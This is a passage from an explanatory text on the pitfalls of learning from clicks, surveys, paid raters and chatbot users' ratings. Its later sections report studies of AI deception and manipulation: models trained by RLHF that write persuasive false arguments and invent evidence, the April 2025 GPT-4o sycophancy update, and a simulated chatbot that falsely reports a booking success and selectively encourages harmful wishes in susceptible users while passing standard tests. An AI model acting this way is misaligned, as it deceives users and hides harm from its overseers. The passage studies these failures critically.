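Judged only by the length of visits, the second and third kinds of content are almost equally good improvements on the original, but one doubles the value of a visit and the other nearly eliminates it. If the service then makes its content slightly more compulsive, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a service can change only p, the content that maximizes the length of visits leaves the user with no net value.

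In their model, some increase in p can leave the user better off if the content is also more enjoyable, so compulsive content is not always bad. They assume that the service wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading behavior rather than from greed. A service that profits from long visits has less reason to correct the mistake.

The model assumes that a user's welfare is whatever the deliberate part of the user values. It also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep returning to a service that makes them worse off.

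### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement on Twitter to users' stated preferences. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

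Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, but users valued the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations more than recent tweets. They valued the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations less than recent political tweets. Its selections also contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted overall, and it was misleading for political tweets.

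Similarly, in the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on people's well-being.

Ranking by stated preference has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets by how much the user wanted to see them, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets reduced that hostility, and another approach is to rank posts by agreement across opposed groups. The study had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

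People can also differ in how far their clicks depart from their stated wishes. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measures this by giving young adults a mock feed of eight posts and a fixed budget of coins to divide among types of content. It counts a gap when someone engages with low-quality news despite giving that type one coin or none. This is a useful way to find people whose clicks may mislead a recommender, but someone might open a dubious story once out of curiosity without wanting more like it. In that case, the click accurately reflects their curiosity and the coins accurately reflect what they want in their feed, so a recommender would be wrong to treat the click as a request for similar stories.

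Services may be able to choose a better target than engagement without losing much engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, X and Reddit, using a browser extension that changed what participants saw. Three of the ten main outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance changed significantly: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there. They concluded that different rankings can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement.

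### Users who steer their recommendations

Impulsive users give too little thought to what happens after a click, while strategic users, like the mother who skipped the nursery rhyme, think ahead.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested how common this is with a music player they built. They analyzed the behavior of 657 people who listened to songs in five-minute sessions. They told some people that the system would give extra weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would use how long they listened, and gave the rest no such information. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences between the groups couldn't come from the music.

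People who thought ratings mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered. Separately, the researchers promised half the participants personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds.

The participants may have been trying to do what the researchers wanted, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. People who thought listening time mattered rated fewer songs than people who got no information, even though neither group's instructions mentioned ratings.

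An increase in ratings doesn't necessarily make them less accurate, since people may be more willing to give honest feedback when they expect to benefit from it. But some of the feedback was clearly false. One participant "hated that Blink 182 song" but gave it a thumbs-up to get similar bands. The rating still correctly indicated an interest in the genre, so a system that accounted for the tactic could learn from it.

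About 47% of participants described using tactics like this on real services. That figure is uncertain because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied widely across ten runs. The music player also told people how it supposedly worked, whereas users of real services usually have to guess.

Strategic behavior makes it harder to compare two versions of a recommender. As Cen and colleagues point out, a new version might get more likes because users are trying to steer it away from what it has been showing them. A developer who only counts likes would conclude that users prefer the new version.

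### Bought clicks

Sellers, musicians and political campaigns can also buy engagement from people or programs that control many accounts. A feedback loop makes this more effective, because fake clicks lead the system to show an item to more real users, some of whom then click on it.

In the earlier example, suppose the owner of B buys 100 clicks on the first day and none afterwards. B now has 140 clicks to A's 60, so the service shows B to 845 people on the second day and A to 155. B gets about 84 real clicks and A about 16. If the service finds and deletes the fake clicks on the third day, B will still be far ahead, and every click recorded on the second day will be genuine. To undo the damage, the service would also have to correct for the extra exposure that the fake clicks gave B.

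Inverse propensity weighting can make attacks that use fake clicks stronger. If an item has a one-in-five chance of being shown to each user, the method counts every click on it as five, including the fake ones. An attacker who targets rarely shown items therefore needs fewer clicks.

### Asking people directly

Satisfaction surveys are one remedy for both unwanted and bought clicks. The service asks people for a judgment instead of inferring it, and it chooses whom to ask, so an attacker can't answer as often as they like.

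Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook surveys users in randomly selected viewing sessions, asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how well a short video matches their interests. Very few videos get an answer, so Meta trains a small model to predict the answers from the main system's existing predictions of behavior. The system then gives videos with high predicted scores a modest boost and moves those with low scores down.

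When Meta's older rules for inferring interest identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised this precision to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

These gains suggest that stated interest and engagement often rise together. But the question doesn't address the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Someone can truthfully say that each of 20 videos matched their interests and still regret the hour spent watching. A question about the whole visit, perhaps asked the next day, would be a better test.

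Surveys also depend on who answers. POPROX, a news recommender for academic studies, used short weekly surveys to try to learn about people who read the headlines in its newsletter without clicking on anything. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few readers completed them.

A low response rate gives fake accounts more influence. If 1% of a survey sample is fake accounts that always answer, and only 5% of real users answer, the fake accounts supply 17% of the answers.

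Real users can distort the results too. Suppose half of a service's 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 2% of the satisfied users and 6% of the dissatisfied ones respond. The service gets 10 satisfied answers and 30 dissatisfied ones, so only a quarter of its users appear to be satisfied.

Meta weights its survey responses to correct for differences in who sees the question and who answers it, but still lists bias in sampling and delivery as a problem to reduce. Weighting for nonresponse is inverse propensity weighting again, using the chance that someone answers instead of the chance that they see an item. In the example, 10 / 0.02 and 30 / 0.06 both give the correct figure of 500. A service can estimate response rates for groups it can identify, such as younger users or people who visit every day. But if dissatisfied people are more likely to answer within every group, the service can't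 correct for this without already knowing what the survey was meant to measure, including how satisfied the people who didn't answer are.

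## Paid raters and the training of language models

Developers who pay people to judge a model's outputs avoid some of the problems with clicks and surveys, because they choose the raters, tell them what to look for, and can stop hiring careless ones. But paid raters still disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, and developers have to work out why before they can fix this.

### Recruiting, instructing and checking raters

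*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. To screen them, the researchers had candidates flag sensitive text, rank answers and write answers to delicate requests. They mostly chose people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time and whose writing scored at least 6 out of 7.

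The instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples, and the researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation.

Anthropic chose its raters differently. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hired people from Upwork and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs. They spot-checked how well people wrote, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. One comparison went like this:

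1. The rater typed a message, such as a request for a function that averages a list.
2. The screen showed two answers.
3. She chose the more helpful and honest one and marked how strongly she preferred it.
4. The conversation continued from the answer she chose, usually for about four comparisons in all.

The researchers discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. If they contributed equally, each person's quirks affected about 4% of the reward model's training data.

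OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers yields K × (K − 1) / 2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Ranking saves time, but one mistake can reverse several comparisons. A rater who accidentally puts the best of nine answers last reverses eight.

Developers also test raters during the work. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI mixed in examples on which several trusted raters had already agreed, and tracked how each freelancer did on them. At first nobody could tell these examples from real work. As training changed the model's style, the two began to look different, so an attentive freelancer could have learned to recognize the test examples and take more care on them.

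### How often raters agree

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared their raters' choices between summaries with their own. Their figures and those of the two 2022 projects are similar, apart from Anthropic's:

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
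| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Raters with researchers | 63% |

Two people who flip coins agree half the time, so 73% may sound low. But suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently finds it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

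q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement is 73% when q is 84%, and 63% when q is about 76%. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to check facts, and found that the raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

Agreement also falls as comparisons get harder. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their disagreement therefore came from problems that discussion could fix, such as overlooked errors or different readings of the task, although some people may have just given way to their colleagues.

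Newer figures are no higher, even for experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of answers, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Researchers often convert such figures to kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

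With chance agreement of 50%, 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.43. The study treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. That limit is too low if the disagreements are random errors. Each expert would then be right about 83% of the time, so a model that was always right would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three 92%.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. When they had first called one answer "slightly better", they preferred it again 59% of the time. The sample is small, but the result suggests that two raters can disagree often without having different tastes.

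Filtering can make published agreement look much better. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, up to five people scored each answer. The researchers removed raters who often disagreed with others, then kept the three closest scores for each answer. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71. If five people give an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, this method keeps 3, 3 and 4 and discards the scores from the two people who thought the answer was poor. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) derived preferences between answers from three to five raters' HelpSteer2 scores and found a kappa of only 0.39.

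### Error, ambiguity and honest difference

Suppose two raters disagree about which of two functions is better. One may have made an error, such as missing that her choice crashes on an empty list. The request may have been ambiguous, such as one to "improve" a function without saying whether to make it faster or easier to read. Or both raters may have understood everything, but one prefers short code and the other prefers code with explanations. More careful raters would help with errors and clearer instructions would help with ambiguity, but a difference in preference isn't a fault in the data.

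Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, examined whether disagreement comes from the examples or from the way researchers ask about them. They gave 33 graduate students 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two students judging each pair. The students scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better answer in each pair.

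The students agreed with each other about equally well in both formats, with kappas of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. But the examples they strongly disagreed about were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An individual student's scores and choices favored the same answer only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate verdict.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the example. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because, with only two raters per example, strong disagreement is partly due to chance. The overlap between formats might have been low even if the students had done the same task twice. The study does show that a developer who throws out "ambiguous" examples will throw out different ones depending on how they asked the raters.

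### Raters without real opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place raters' answers on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, which raters with no view give only because the task requires an answer. In the middle are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. At the other end are genuine preferences, which are stable over time and across wordings of the question. A separate category covers faults in the measurement, such as when a rater misunderstands the task.

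A person with a genuine preference should answer consistently, and four proposed tests check for this. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these tests would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when her colleagues take it to mean "informative".

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to two public datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as faults in the measurement and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only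 inconsistent scores and depend on the researchers' own reading of each case.

In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. When the same person scored two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Filtering out inconsistent raters reportedly changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The reported shift of over 13 points out of 100 in average ratings is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five raters came from the more consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the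 less consistent half. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore come from using a different panel and not from removing bad answers.

The measure of consistency in this analysis is debatable too. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt about child harm therefore counts as more consistent than one who scores mild cases differently from severe ones, even if the second rater never contradicts herself. This may partly explain why "consistent" raters found the prompts more harmful.

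These results don't show how common non-attitudes are in the private data that companies use for training. Both datasets include contested questions of value, and people are less likely to have settled views on those than on whether a program works. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that more widely used datasets rarely have the same person judge the same item twice, so outsiders can't run the test on them. The researchers also haven't shown that filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

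A company could easily check its own raters. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Should a developer drop an outlier?

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. One rater agreed less with the other five (0.49) than they did with each other (0.56), so the researchers excluded that rater. Whether that was the right choice depends on why the study used raters.

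Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that the developer should follow their decisions because they represent the people the system affects. Each role implies a different way to treat a rater who disagrees with the rest:

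| Role | Whom to hire | Whether to drop the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, if she disagrees with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Only if she is probably wrong |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | No, unless her answers don't reflect her views |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | No, even if the designers think she is wrong |

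When raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, their agreement with each other doesn't matter. If only one of six raters judges as the designers do, the designers should keep her and drop the other five. When raters provide evidence about facts, her disagreement with the others is a reason to check her answers before deciding whether to drop her. When they provide evidence about public opinion, dropping her makes the public look more united than it is.

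Under the authority model, raters are what Coyne calls a small legislature. A polling company could replace one rater with another who has similar views and lose nothing, but removing a legislator for her votes undermines the reason for obeying the rest. Coyne doubts that raters have such authority unless they are a representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

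Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Their 75% agreement cutoff for raters makes sense for that purpose. Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not remove them for disagreeing. Coyne classifies these raters' judgments as evidence.

Problems arise when a developer mixes the roles. If raters are asked only to choose the more "harmless" answer, some may apply company policy, while others apply their own knowledge or their neighbors' standards. A company could also hire only people who agree with it, then say that the public decided how its chatbot behaves. Coyne recommends splitting the task. For example, doctors could judge whether medical advice is accurate, while a representative panel judges how blunt it should be.

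### Raters who ask a chatbot

Developers who pay for human judgment may not get it, because raters may use a language model to do the work. In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, estimated that crowdworkers had used a language model for about a third of the summaries they wrote in a study. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which 34% of people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, admitted using a language model to answer open-ended questions.

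Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, used GPT-3.5 to look for AI-written answers in seven surveys. It flagged 6% of answers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 31% of answers from 2023 and 2024. If it caught every AI-written answer and still wrongly flagged 6% of human ones, about 26% of the later answers were AI-written.

That estimate is unreliable because GPT-4 wrongly flagged over 40% of the 2021 answers. A stricter method, which looked for close matches to answers that models had written in advance, flagged only 2% to 3% of answers in the later surveys. This method would miss anyone who reworded the model's answer.

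Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some. The most common signs were a typical AI style and unusually fast answers. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

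All these studies concern written text. Ratings are harder to check, because a rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice leaves no writing to examine. If many raters use the same chatbot, its biases become a systematic error in the ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agree with each other more than people do, so raters who use chatbots would probably agree unusually often. A developer who keeps the raters with the highest agreement would then be selecting the ones who use a chatbot.

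### Answers that convince without being right

Even honest, careful raters have limited time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to exploit that limit. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

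The researchers trained the models with RLHF and had people judge outputs from before and after. They used two reward models for the questions, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests. The error rate in the table is the share of all judgments that were wrong. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct:

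| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Error rate before and after | Wrong outputs accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the specific reward model, people did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

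After training, the model made more coherent false arguments and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the program the model wrote before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, inspected the code and found serious problems with this experiment. During training, the program cut each passage off after 482 tokens, so the model usually didn't have the information it needed to answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it.

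Their full account on the forum LessWrong describes a new run with the general reward model, in which both models saw the whole passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. This time, correctness rose with the reward. When they again withheld part of the passage but kept the other changes, the model became much less accurate. Its correctness still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

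Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. For the programs, they found that the code had cut off about 30% of the task descriptions, but they doubt this explains most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that real raters often can't check long documents either.

The original experiment is still good evidence that training can make false answers more persuasive when whoever rewards them can't check the facts, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this by default. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users.

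### Experts, AI raters and checkable tasks

Developers can respond by hiring people who are harder to fool. Specialists in science, programming or particular languages supplied 54% of the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor to HelpSteer2. But expertise helps less when a question has no factual answer. The experts in the DeepResearch study had a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts.

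AI raters are much cheaper than human raters, and Coyne cites early studies in which they worked about as well or better. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three AI raters with panels of three experts on 100 samples. The best AI rater, GPT-5-Thinking, agreed with the experts' majority 75% of the time, while the majority vote of all three AI raters agreed with it only 69% of the time.

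The AI raters were also far stricter than the experts. They agreed with the experts at least 89% of the time when the experts judged that an answer failed a requirement, but at most 49% of the time when the experts judged that it met the requirement. A developer can correct for strictness that affects all answers equally, but strictness does more damage if it affects mainly one kind of answer.

For some tasks, a developer can replace the rater with a check, such as running a program on known inputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The check has to be thorough, though. The programming tasks came with 34 tests on average, and the models had produced the misleading programs when they were rewarded for passing only the two easiest.

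Writing in 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues say checkable tasks may make human preferences less important, but they still describe preferences as central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. For example, no test can settle how blunt a chatbot should be with someone whose business plan won't work.

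## Learning from the ratings and reactions of chatbot users

A paid rater loses nothing when a chatbot correctly tells a stranger that her business plan won't work, but the stranger may have spent a year on the plan. If the developer trains on users' reactions, the chatbot learns from her rating, which she can give seconds after reading the answer, long before she knows whether it saved her money.

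### Approval and benefit

Approval is how favorably a user reacts to an answer. Benefit is how much better off the answer leaves her, by her own standards and after its consequences have played out. The two usually go together, since users dislike code that crashes and directions to the wrong station. They diverge when the truth is unwelcome, when users can't check an answer, or when they won't feel its effects until later.

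Training on approval tends to widen the gap. Suppose

approval = benefit + appeal

where appeal covers everything pleasant about an answer that doesn't help the user, such as flattery. Suppose too that benefit and appeal vary independently among the answers a model could give, each following a bell curve with the same spread. If the developer selects answers that score two points higher on approval, they will be only one point higher on benefit, on average. Training gradually uses up the easy ways to be more useful, and after that the model's answers differ mainly in appeal. Once appeal has three times the spread of benefit, benefit makes up only a tenth of any gain in approval. Where flattery takes the place of a warning, approval can rise while benefit falls.

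Researchers call this failure sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested its effect on people who got advice about a conflict. They trusted a sycophantic model more than a non-sycophantic one, thought its answers were better and were more inclined to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often. The study measured intentions rather than actions, and some people may have had good reason not to make peace. But a developer who saw only the ratings would have picked the sycophantic model without learning that it made people less willing to repair the conflict.

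### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update included changes to memory and to how recent the data were, along with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably added to the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

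A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays exactly as it was. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so take an invented case. The primary reward gives 1.0 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that agrees with her, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has a share w of the total weight, the correction leads by

0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w

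With a share of 30%, training still favors the correction. With 50%, it favors agreement.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the new model with other users' reactions to the old one. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

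The A/B test was poor evidence on this point, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs clicks, the same signal it had just used for training. A model that had learned to win approval at users' expense would do well on such a test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

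OpenAI then promised to treat behavior problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer even with many other checks in place. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs reward, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without that reward to see whether the sycophancy went away.

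### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's judgments makes a model more sycophantic. They consider requests in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. If training pushes only gently toward higher reward, agreement becomes more common when

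average reward of agreeing answers > average reward of correcting answers

The averages cover the answers the model already tends to give. If it never agrees with the false belief, training has nothing to amplify.

When training pushes harder, the highest scores matter more than the averages. This is easiest to see in best-of-N selection, where the model writes N answers and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the rate of agreement by exactly

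N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of U^(N−1). With N = 64, U^(N−1) is 0.53 for an answer at the 99th percentile and about 0.001 for one at the 90th, so the covariance depends almost entirely on which answers score highest.

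Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time. The reward model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for corrections and from 0.1 to 1.1 for agreement. This is a slight preference, since an agreeing answer would outscore a correction only about 60% of the time. Best-of-N selection turns it into a strong one:

| Answers to choose from (N) | Chance that the chosen answer agrees |
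|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 16 | 42% |
| 64 | 78% |

An agreeing answer that scores above 1 outscores every possible correction. Only one answer in 50 does this, but a batch of 64 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one.

The gap in reward comes from the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, but it doesn't simply follow the majority. In the Bradley-Terry model, it depends on the average log-odds that people prefer agreement to correction. Suppose people prefer agreement 60 to 40 in nine comparisons and correction 99 to 1 in a tenth. The log-odds are +0.41 nine times and −4.60 once, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model scores correction higher overall. A few errors that nearly everyone rejects can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

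Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because she is likely to hold any misconception it contains. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, chatbot users are more biased teachers than paid raters who judge strangers' conversations.

Researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Optimizing a reward therefore often makes a model more truthful, but a developer who looks only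 at the overall average could miss the questions where it makes the model less truthful.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a way to detect both whether an answer agrees with a belief and whether that belief is false. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

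### Manipulation of a susceptible few

Users differ in how they respond to flattery, and a model can learn to treat them differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with users simulated by language models, since deploying a potentially manipulative chatbot to real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked with the simulated users, another model rated the conversations as those users would, and training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

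When every user rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give them. In one task, it had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and reacted badly to hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then tested a therapy setting in which only 2% of the users were susceptible. These users gave good ratings when the chatbot supported a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. After training, the chatbot encouraged the susceptible users' harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so a chatbot can use other cues to tell the two groups apart.

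Such targeting is hard to detect. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no susceptible user. This chatbot also scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, the harmful behavior fell only a little. The chatbot's test scores improved, which could have falsely reassured a developer. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the therapy setting the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

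The main limitation is that the researchers built the susceptible users themselves, so the experiments can't show how common such people are, or whether real ratings, which are rare and inconsistent, would be enough for a model to learn from. The experiments do show that a model can learn to identify and exploit such people if they exist and reveal themselves in conversation.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Claude might, for instance, confirm a user's story of being persecuted or write every message the user sends in a romance. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and these signs generally went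 along with more potential for harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some real users do seem to reward answers that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, although some users did regret sending messages that Claude had drafted. People may also rate personal conversations more warmly regardless of the answers. The study doesn't reproduce the central finding of the simulations, because it doesn't show that anyone's ratings taught Claude to treat vulnerable people differently.

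### Where users are good teachers

The case for learning from users is strongest when they have to use the result themselves. For example, a programmer will run the code she keeps, and she knows her project far better than any paid rater could.

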